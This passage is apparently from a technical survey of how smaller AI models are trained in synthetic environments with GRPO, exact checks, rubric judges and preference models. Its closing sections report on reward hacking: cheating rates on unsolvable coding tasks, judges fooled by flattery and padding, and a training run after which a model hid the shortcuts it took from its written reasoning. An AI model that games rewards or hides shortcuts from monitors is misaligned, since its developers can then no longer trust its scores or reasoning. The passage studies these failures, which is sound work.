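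The web contains few such records, so large models often help create the tasks as well. For a customer service task, one model can invent a customer whose parcel is late and write that customer's messages, another can simulate the shop's database, and the teacher can handle the complaint. But a simulated database may contradict itself or accept a request that a real one would reject, and the student then trains on those mistakes.

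*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to OpenThoughts, avoids this weakness by giving the teacher a real computer environment, isolated from other systems. The teacher in most experiments was GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model. The researchers compared 95 ways of producing tasks, some written by people and others by models. For each, they recorded 10,000 trajectories and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix reported faults in real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains varied command-line tasks.

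| Source of the tasks | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Smith, a set of synthetic software faults | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Questions from SuperUser, a computer help forum | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| AgentTuning-OS, the lowest-ranked source | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| The four best sources in equal parts | 29.3 | 8.2 |

Each source helped most on the benchmark it resembled, so a developer could easily raise one score without making a better agent. Mixing four sources gave more balanced results. OpenThoughts had found that using at most two sources per subject worked best, but agents' tasks vary more than mathematics problems do.

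Raoof and colleagues also asked models to make the tasks harder or add new requirements. None of the six methods reliably improved on the original tasks. Selecting tasks that drew long responses from GPT-5 raised the average score to 17.4, compared with 14.1 for random selection. Keeping the trajectories with more turns also helped. As in the earlier project, the model with the highest benchmark scores was not necessarily the best teacher.

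They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the strongest earlier model with open training data, had started from the same Qwen model and used 264,000 examples.

| Test | Qwen3-32B before training | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThoughts-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
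| MedAgentBench | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

Five of the tests in the average, including the finance and medical ones, played no part in choosing the data. The new model beat the original Qwen3-32B on all five and Nemotron-Terminal on four, so its gains go beyond the benchmarks that guided its design. It still failed almost three quarters of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

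Raoof and colleagues improved results further by training an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded trajectories and then with reinforcement learning. It scored higher on average than their best 8-billion-parameter model trained with only one of the two stages.

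## Environments in which the smaller model practises

A recorded trajectory shows a student model only what a larger model did. An environment, which the larger model may have written, lets the student try different commands and see what happens.

### The parts of an environment

An environment for an agent needs a task text, a starting state, tools, a verifier that scores the result, and limits on time, steps and text length. It also needs a reset that restores the starting state before each attempt.

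Limits on tokens and steps affect what the student learns, because an attempt that reaches a limit before finishing usually scores zero, even if it was going well. When Mistral trained the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* with reinforcement learning, a noticeable share of attempts hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. Mistral raised it to 80,000, and the models did better on the hardest problems. Agents need even higher limits. In the software tests reported in *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek allows 500 steps and 512,000 tokens, with only a command line and a file editor as tools.

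### One repair task from start to score

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek turned past bug fixes into environments. DeepSeek searched millions of bug reports on GitHub, each paired with a code change made in response, and kept those with a reasonable description, a known fix and tests. An agent running on V3.2 then installed each project and its dependencies. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't make any passing test fail. This produced tens of thousands of environments.

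An invented example shows what a student does in one. A web shop splits its products into pages, and the last page is missing.

1. The training software copies the faulty project into a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, but leaves out the tests for the repair.
2. The student reads the report: a list of 25 products, at 10 per page, shows only two pages.
3. It searches the code and finds a line that divides 25 by 10 and rounds 2.5 down to 2.
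4. It edits the line, runs the tests it can see and ends the attempt.
5. The verifier adds the hidden tests and runs them all. One requires three pages for 25 products, and another requires two pages for 20.
6. The software records the reward and deletes the sandbox.

A student that rounds the page count up instead of down passes both tests and gets a reward of 1. A student that still rounds down but then adds a page passes the test with 25 products but fails the one with 20, because it produces an empty third page. It gets a reward of 0, with no indication of which line was wrong.

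### How attempts become a training signal

Most of the systems in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. The student makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

Advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

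If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73 and each failure has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of every token in that attempt. A useless command in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely too, and this effect averages out only over many groups.

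The algorithm also limits how much one batch of attempts can change the student. If the limit is 20 percent, the algorithm stops raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt once that probability is 20 percent higher than when the student wrote the token. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though DeepSeek found that mathematics training can work better with a weak penalty or none.

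DeepSeek-V3.2 leaves out the division by the standard deviation when calculating advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference book on these methods, points out that this division gives extra weight to tasks that the student nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With one success in eight attempts, the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 with the division and 0.88 without it. With four successes, the figures are 1 and 0.5.

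### Why difficulty has to fit the student

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the rewards. The same happens if all eight succeed. For a student with success rate *p* and a group of *G* attempts, the chance of this is:

(1 − p)^G + p^G

If the student succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). It would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

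| Student's success rate | Groups of eight that teach nothing | Spread of rewards, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.048 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.090 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.188 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.250 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.090 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.010 |

The last column is the variance of the rewards. The average reward is *p*. A success lies 1 − p above it and happens with probability *p*, while a failure lies *p* below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance is therefore:

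p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

The squared term at the end is never negative, so the variance peaks at 1/4, when the student succeeds half the time.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, connect this variance to how much a model can learn from a task. They compare the current model with the best one that training could reach under a drift penalty of strength β, and state that the KL divergence between them is at least p(1 − p) / 2β², where p is the current model's success rate. This is a good approximation when the penalty is strong, but the divergence can be smaller. When p is 0.9 and β is 1, their own exact formula gives 0.035, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.045. The practical advice still holds, because the model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves.

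### Bringing a task within reach

The simplest remedy is to discard tasks that are too easy or too hard. Bae and colleagues had the student attempt each problem 16 times during training, dropped problems outside a chosen range of success rates, and drew new ones until the batch was full. The average score on five mathematics tests was higher than with ordinary GRPO, by 4.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, with fewer than half the weight updates. The student still has to generate attempts at the discarded problems, so computation falls by less than the number of updates does.

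A larger model can make a hard task teachable by completing the first steps for the student, which filtering cannot do. Suppose a task has five steps and the student gets each one right 40 percent of the time, so it completes all five in 1 percent of attempts. If the larger model supplies the first three steps, the student succeeds in 16 percent of attempts, and the share of eight-attempt groups without a success falls from 92 to 25 percent. The developer can then reduce the number of supplied steps to two, then one, then none.

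Fine-tuning on traces before practice has a similar effect. DeepSeek's first round of training for V3.2 only needed to make the model produce the desired kind of attempt occasionally. With groups of eight attempts, even raising the success rate from 1 to 10 percent cuts the share of groups without a success from 92 to 43 percent.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined a few teacher-written solutions with a graded curriculum. They let 7- and 8-billion-parameter models try each mathematics problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took. A teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond its reach. After fine-tuning on these solutions, the model practised with GRPO on a range of problems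 that Cai and colleagues chose using new attempt counts. They ran this cycle three times. The share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, adjust the environments themselves. They measure how often the student solves a command-line task, then have a language model rewrite it to be harder, easier or merely different. The choice depends on a score that is highest when the predicted success rate is 50 percent:

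Score = exp( −(predicted success rate − 0.5)² / 0.08 )

The method assumes that making a task harder lowers the student's success rate by 0.25. A task that the student solves 90 percent of the time scores 0.14 unchanged and 0.75 after being made harder. The rewriting model has to change the instructions, files, solution and tests together, because the old tests would reward the wrong behaviour if only the instructions changed.

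With 100 of these environments, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 40.0 to 49.2 percent on one set of terminal tasks and from 23.0 to 29.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Models with as few as 4 billion parameters gained at least 6.8 points on the first set. A fixed recipe for rewriting tasks brought the 35-billion-parameter model to 46.8 percent on that set. Most of its gain therefore came from practising in generated environments, and the remaining 2.4 points came from choosing their difficulty.

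### How large models write environments

For DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent wrote environments for everyday tasks such as planning a trip. It gathered data from the internet into a database, wrote tools for searching it, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a verifier, both written as code. If the verifier rejected the solution, the agent corrected the solution or the verifier. It then gradually made the task harder, adding tools when needed.

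One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, while staying within spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a few lines of code can check it.

DeepSeek let V3.2 try every task 100 times and kept those it solved at least once, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 succeeded in 12 percent of first attempts and GPT-5 in 62 percent. The threshold suits a model with 671 billion parameters that trains on large groups of attempts at each task. A task that V3.2 solves 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of being kept. A smaller student would probably solve it even less often, so a developer who reused these tasks for downscaling would have to filter them again.

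Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, built environments on a much larger scale at Apple. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 64 imitation apps, such as shops and messaging services, with 10,472 tools between them. It then wrote tasks, verifiers, starting databases and solutions. The software kept a task only if it passed two checks:

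- The verifier reports failure on the untouched starting state.
- The verifier reports success after the solution has run.

These checks remove tasks that are already complete and tasks whose solution fails, but a verifier can pass both and still accept wrong results. For example, if the task is to buy a red mug and the verifier only tests whether there is a new order, it also rewards a student that buys a blue mug. Such loopholes allow reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task.

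The solution can also be misleading. Gemini had access to the whole database when it wrote the solution, so the code might use a product number that the student couldn't get from any tool. DeepSeek reduces this risk by not letting the solution read the database directly. Both companies also had a model attempt the tasks without such help.

Apple's experiment compared different ways of adding variety to the training tasks. The number of tasks is the number of apps, times the instructions per app, times the starting databases per instruction. As the total grew to 458,752, new apps and new databases became more valuable than further instructions for the same apps. A formula that included the mix of apps, instructions and databases predicted the scores of the most expensive training runs with an average error of 0.03 on the paper's normalised scale, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used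 only the total number of tasks.

Szot and colleagues fine-tuned the students in those 849 runs on successful attempts by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, rather than having them practise, because reinforcement learning would have cost too much. The best mix for practice may be different.

Results from other systems also suggest that the number of environments matters less than their contents. *EnvSched* (2026) lists the sizes of several collections, and *ProgAgent* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3-8B trained on those collections. Each score is an average across four sets of tool-use tasks.

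| Training environments | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 5.9 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 5.9 |

The largest collection brought no gain on these tasks. EnvFactory matched EnvScaler with fewer than half as many environments and 953 tasks, compared with EnvScaler's roughly 7,000. *EnvFactory* (2026) attributes its efficiency partly to rewriting explicit lists of instructions as the vaguer requests people make. ProgAgent's own model scored 18.3, but its developers chose the tests and the software that ran them, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

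Developers also build environments for still smaller models. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes an agent that read documentation for thousands of real tools and built databases and working programs to match. The agent set the difficulty of each task by how long the chain of tool calls was, how hard the information was to find, and how much the student had to infer. *ToolSpace* (2026) uses Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, to write tasks and example trajectories for larger students, with 8, 35 and 744 billion parameters.

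### Running the sandboxes

Writing environments takes little computing compared with running them. Wu and colleagues used fewer than 3 million tokens to produce their 100 environments, about as many as six attempts at a task would use at 512,000 tokens each. A training step with 1,000 tasks and eight attempts at each needs 8,000 separate sandboxes, and a slow command in any of them can leave expensive AI chips idle.

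DeepSeek built a platform, DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec), for V4's training and testing. A single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Developers can choose among four kinds of sandbox through the same interface: a ready-made process for a single function call, a container that shares the host's operating system, a small virtual machine with stronger isolation, and a full virtual machine that can run any operating system.

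DSec's small virtual machines share a read-only disk image, because copying a complete disk for every attempt would take too long. Each machine fetches the image's contents as it needs them and writes its own changes to a separate layer. The platform can also save a snapshot and resume from it within milliseconds.

Training jobs on DeepSeek's cluster can stop at any moment if a more urgent job takes the chips or a machine breaks. DSec therefore logs every command and its result. When the job resumes, DSec returns the logged results instead of running the commands again, so that, for example, the same order isn't placed twice.

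An interrupted attempt must also resume from where it stopped. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of interruption each minute. A ten-minute attempt then finishes without interruption 90 percent of the time, and a 100-minute attempt only 37 percent of the time. If the software restarted interrupted attempts from scratch, short ones would be over-represented among those that finished, and the model would learn to write less. To avoid this bias, DeepSeek saves each token as the model writes it.

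### Does practice add ability or only sharpen it?

GRPO can only reward what the student has already produced, so practice may only make the student's occasional successes more frequent. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If practice adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

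Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained copy by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Students distilled from a stronger teacher, by contrast, could solve problems that the original model could not.

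Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how reinforcement learning changes individual answers. It had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the original model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and raised the original model's score to 18.4 percent. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2 percent.

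Practice therefore changed few decisions, but the original model's preferences were not enough to identify them. A sampling method that favours answers to which the original model already assigns high probability gave no consistent gain on AIME. This result counts against the simplest version of the sharpening view, in which training only exaggerates existing preferences.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) report in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that practice does add to agents' abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching a small set of documents. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. The fine-tuned version learned from worked examples for the same 200 questions.

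| Task | Original | Fine-tuned | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After GRPO, the model solved five dependent-search problems that the original model had not, and failed one that the original had solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. In mathematics, which the model had not practised, it gained three problems and lost three. The original may also be able to solve some of the newly solved problems, but only rarely. With a 2 percent chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 64 attempts 27 percent of the time. The evidence for a difference between practice and imitation is stronger, since the GRPO model solved nine dependent-search problems that the fine-tuned model did not, while the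 fine-tuned model solved only one that the GRPO model did not. But Zhai and colleagues built the worked examples used for fine-tuning from the dataset's annotations, so the experiment does not compare practice with learning from a large model.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer the best explanation for the conflicting results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, because they controlled everything their models had seen. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic stories of 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO at different difficulties. Practice within that range improved single attempts but never pass@128. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only sometimes, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Ordinary mathematics tests mostly contain problems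 of a familiar kind, which would explain what Yue and colleagues saw. The models were tiny and the stories artificial, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models.

Sharpening is also hard to distinguish from new ability when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small skills the model already has until it can chain them into solutions it could not reach before. A model that gets each of ten steps right 40 percent of the time completes all ten in about one attempt in 10,000, so 256 attempts would usually all fail. If practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 80 percent, the model completes all ten in 11 percent of attempts.

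Practising in these environments does not teach a student facts it never learned. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes a student trained only on teacher answers to questions the student could already solve. It improved on easier questions and got worse on the hardest, much like a student trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that distillation expands what a student can do when the teacher adds new knowledge, and that the teacher's reasoning style alone is not enough.

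### Practice and unfamiliar environments

DeepSeek tested whether gains from synthetic tasks carry over to new environments by training an early version of V3.2 with reinforcement learning on those tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments were not used in its training. A version that practised only coding and web search did not improve on these benchmarks, although its training environments used real tools. Variety seems to have mattered more than realism, but V3.2 is far larger than the students in downscaling, so the result may not apply to them.

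The evidence that practice on one kind of task improves performance on others is more mixed for smaller models. Wu and colleagues trained student models on terminal tasks, and the 35-billion-parameter one also rose from 73.4 to 77.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a related test of software repair. Learning to search did not improve Zhai and colleagues' model at mathematics. In controlled experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, practice carried over to a new kind of story only if pre-training had included simple examples of it. It was not enough for these examples to make up 0.1 percent of the pre-training data, but with 1 percent the models could learn even the 20-operation versions through practice.

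## Rewards for the smaller model

Each attempt in an environment ends with a reward, and training makes the student better at whatever earns it, so the reward has to measure what the developer wants. It also has to take little compute to produce. A run of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, needs 8 million rewards, and a small student uses so little compute that scoring an attempt can take more than generating it. The reward also has to be hard to exploit, because some of those 8 million attempts will probably score well without doing the task.

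### Exact checks

In mathematics and programming, a short program can usually compute the reward, and *DeepSeek-V4* recommends simple rules or test cases for all tasks that are easy to check.

Such checks take almost no compute, and persuasive writing has no effect on them, but they still make mistakes. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and two of eight attempts are right, one ending in 1/2 and the other in 0.5. A program that compares the text literally accepts only the first. Under GRPO, the accepted attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the one ending in 0.5 gets −0.38, the same as the wrong attempts, so training makes a correct solution less likely.

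Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because the student can learn to repeat them. If 1 percent of attempts pass by exploiting a loophole in the tests, a step with 8,000 attempts rewards the loophole 80 times. On a task the student can't otherwise solve, the attempt that uses the loophole is often the only success in its group and gets the full advantage of 2.65. A weak student fails more tasks, so it has more groups where this can happen.

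*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes an experiment on tasks whose rules are written as code, so every attempt can be checked exactly. A student model with 4 billion parameters was trained on deliberately degraded checks, such as one that covered only the outcome or one that used outdated rules, while the exact check recorded the correct score for each attempt. Degraded checks that still ranked the answers correctly, including a judge model, did no harm.

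This is plausible under GRPO, where a judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high, or gives every answer half its correct score, produces exactly the same advantages as a perfect judge. The harmful errors are those that rank a worse answer above a better one.

### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

No short program can check whether an explanation is clear or medical advice is complete. For such tasks, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for one question, and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), whose science and medical questions several later studies reuse, compares this method with simpler rewards on a 7-billion-parameter student. In one, a judge grades the whole answer from 1 to 10, and in another, the judge also has a reference answer for comparison.

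Mistral used rubrics in the second stage of reinforcement learning for its reasoning models, after a first stage on mathematics, code and images. According to *Ministral 3*, the reward was the share of rubric criteria met. The second stage improved chat and instruction following without lowering scores in science and mathematics.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted version:

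Reward = (weights of desired properties present + weights of undesired properties absent) / (sum of all weights)

Here is an invented rubric for the question "Why does ice float on water?", applied to two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains that bonds hold the molecules further apart in ice | 4 | Met | Not met |
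| Mentions that most substances are denser as solids | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Stays under 80 words | 2 | Met | Met |
| Makes no false statement | 3 | Met | Met |
| **Share of criteria met** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Weighted reward** | | 14/15 = 0.93 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

Mistral's reward doesn't score A higher than B, although A contains the explanation and B only a side remark. With the weights, A scores higher. Both rewards also give partial credit, so the student can learn even from a group without a perfect answer.

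*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed weights reflect how important a criterion is, but not how well it separates the answers the student is currently writing. The paper uses a statistical model from educational testing that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about an answer's quality. With a 4-billion-parameter student, this raised the average score on four sets of questions by 1.7 points over standard GRPO.

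### What judging costs

Scoring with rubrics takes far more computation than exact checks. Suppose a student model with 4 billion parameters generates an answer, and a judge model with 8 billion processes it once for each criterion, with an average of 7.5 criteria per answer. Because the judge is twice as large and processes the text 7.5 times, judging takes about 15 times as much computation as generating the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this repetition by putting all the criteria into one request.

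In *Autorubric* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it trained for 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. The paper reports a cost of about $12 for the 12,800 answers, or a tenth of a cent each. At that price, 8 million rewards would cost $7,500.

A judge can be much smaller than this if the developer reads its verdict from the numbers inside the network instead of having it write "yes" or "no". Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave Qwen3 models a question, an answer and one criterion. They fed the network's internal numbers at the last token to a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained the probe on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43 for 500 answers,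 and left the judge's own weights unchanged.

They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter student on science questions with different judges. Agreement in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how well each type of judge matched GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Student's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
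| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced the best student. The probe used 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for the 8-billion-parameter judge, which generated written verdicts. The whole run took 8.9 hours with the probe and 11.2 hours with the judge. This saving was smaller because the software ran many judge requests in parallel.

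The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they were trained to imitate GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also gave the final scores. In separate checks, the score of the student trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe rose from 33.5 to 38.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, and human readers preferred its answers to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases. These checks confirm that the student improved, but they don't show that the probe was the better judge.

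### Learned preferences

Some qualities, such as tone, are hard to put into criteria. A preference model learns them from pairs of answers for which someone has marked the better one. The traditional kind gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores so that:

Probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time.

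Mistral's preference model reads both answers together and directly predicts which one is better. In the last stage of post-training, the student writes two answers to a prompt and the preference model gives a probability *P* that A is better. In simplified form, the student then minimises:

Loss = −P × ln σ(m) − (1 − P) × ln σ(−m)

Here *m* is a constant times the difference between how much training has raised the log-probability of A and how much it has raised that of B, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m). The older version of this method sets *P* to 1, treating the preferred answer as a certain winner, so the loss keeps falling however large *m* gets. If *P* is 0.7, the loss is lowest when σ(m) is also 0.7, at m = 0.85. A narrow preference therefore has only a limited effect on the student.

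This stage substantially improved the chat scores of Mistral's 14- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, though it did better in Mistral's own tests with human raters. Preference training the teacher also helps the small model. For supervised fine-tuning, a teacher with preference training was always substantially better than one without it, and the advantage remained after the student's own preference training.

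### A model that judges its own answers

DeepSeek replaced traditional preference models in V4 because they need a lot of human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, it uses rubrics and a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning about an answer before scoring it. The reward model is the same network as the model being trained, so reinforcement learning improves both its scoring and its answers. DeepSeek reports that a small but varied set of human annotations was enough.

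*DeepSeek-V4* describes this method for both of its models, which would mean that V4-Flash, not the larger Pro, scores Flash's answers during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek calls the scoring "highly robust" but did not publish a comparison with a separate judge. A model that makes an error because it lacks a fact is likely to miss that error when it grades, and training the judge on human annotations corrects this only where the annotations cover the fact.

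### Rewards for brevity

A small model that writes three times as much as a large one may save nothing. If a user can recognise a failure and try again, and attempts are independent, then:

Cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token / success rate

The prices and success rates below are invented.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per 1,000 solved tasks |
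|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 | 5,000 | 80% | $62.50 |
| Small, wordy | $3 | 15,000 | 70% | $64.29 |
| Small, after training for brevity | $3 | 7,000 | 68% | $30.88 |

The wordy model's price is less than a third of the large model's, but it costs slightly more to use. Training it to be brief halves its cost, even though it then solves slightly fewer tasks.

One way to train for brevity is to reduce the reward for long correct answers:

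Reward = c × (1 − λ × x)

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and *x* grows from 0 at a length the developer considers acceptable to 1 at an upper limit. With λ = 0.2, an acceptable length of 4,000 tokens and a limit of 12,000, a correct answer of 8,000 tokens earns 0.9. The longest correct answer earns 0.8, which is still more than any wrong answer earns.

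Multiplying by *c* matters because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, a group of eight failed attempts might contain four long ones with a reward of −0.01 and four short ones with a reward of 0. GRPO would subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation of 0.005, giving advantages of −1 and +1, and the student would learn to stop early on hard problems. With the formula above, all eight get a reward of 0, so their advantages are also 0.

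The same division makes the penalty depend on the task's difficulty. If all eight attempts are correct, the shorter ones get higher advantages than the longer ones, so the student learns to be brief on easy tasks. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 even if it is very long, the same as it would without the penalty.

V4-Pro and V4-Flash can each answer without written reasoning, reason at moderate length, or reason as thoroughly as possible. To produce these modes, DeepSeek trains separate specialists with different length penalties and maximum text lengths, though it does not give the formulas. A user of Flash can then pay for long reasoning only when the task needs it.

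Training data also affects response length. When Mistral added more long reasoning traces to the fine-tuning data for its ordinary chat models, their science and mathematics scores rose, but their responses then contained too much second-guessing and backtracking for general conversation.

### How students exploit rewards

Evaluators can measure reward hacking in programming by using problems that have no legitimate solution, so a model can pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives a hacking rate of 37.5 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, a large model from April 2026, and 45.0 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With an instruction not to cheat, the rate fell to 20.0 percent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6.

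Judge models have different weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical exploits. It also presents a testbed that plants known biases in a judge to study how they lead to reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models added long assessments of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers responded by adding criteria against this.

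Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. They trained it on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but three frontier models unanimously rejected. They also had frontier models rate the answers on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric, and tested the models trained on medical questions on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

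| Result | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the end |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

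By step 450, the student trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench. Its training reward was still rising, so a developer watching only that reward would not have noticed the decline.

The most common error, a third of all cases, was to accept an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a drug's name but not the required dose. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions but about a seventh as often.

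The padding came from the rubrics more than from the judges. About 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent to correctness or to leaving something out. Training with the strong judge raised the student's medical answers by 1.07 points for completeness on the seven-point scale, but lowered them by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The frontier models chose the trained student's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

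That is strong evidence of a faulty reward, since the same class of judges reversed its preference depending on whether it used the rubric. It does not prove that the imbalanced weights were the cause, because the experiment did not include a rebalanced rubric. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### Google's accidental penalty on reasoning

Reasoning models often write about a shortcut before they take one. Penalising this written reasoning to prevent cheating can make them less likely to mention the shortcuts they still take. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

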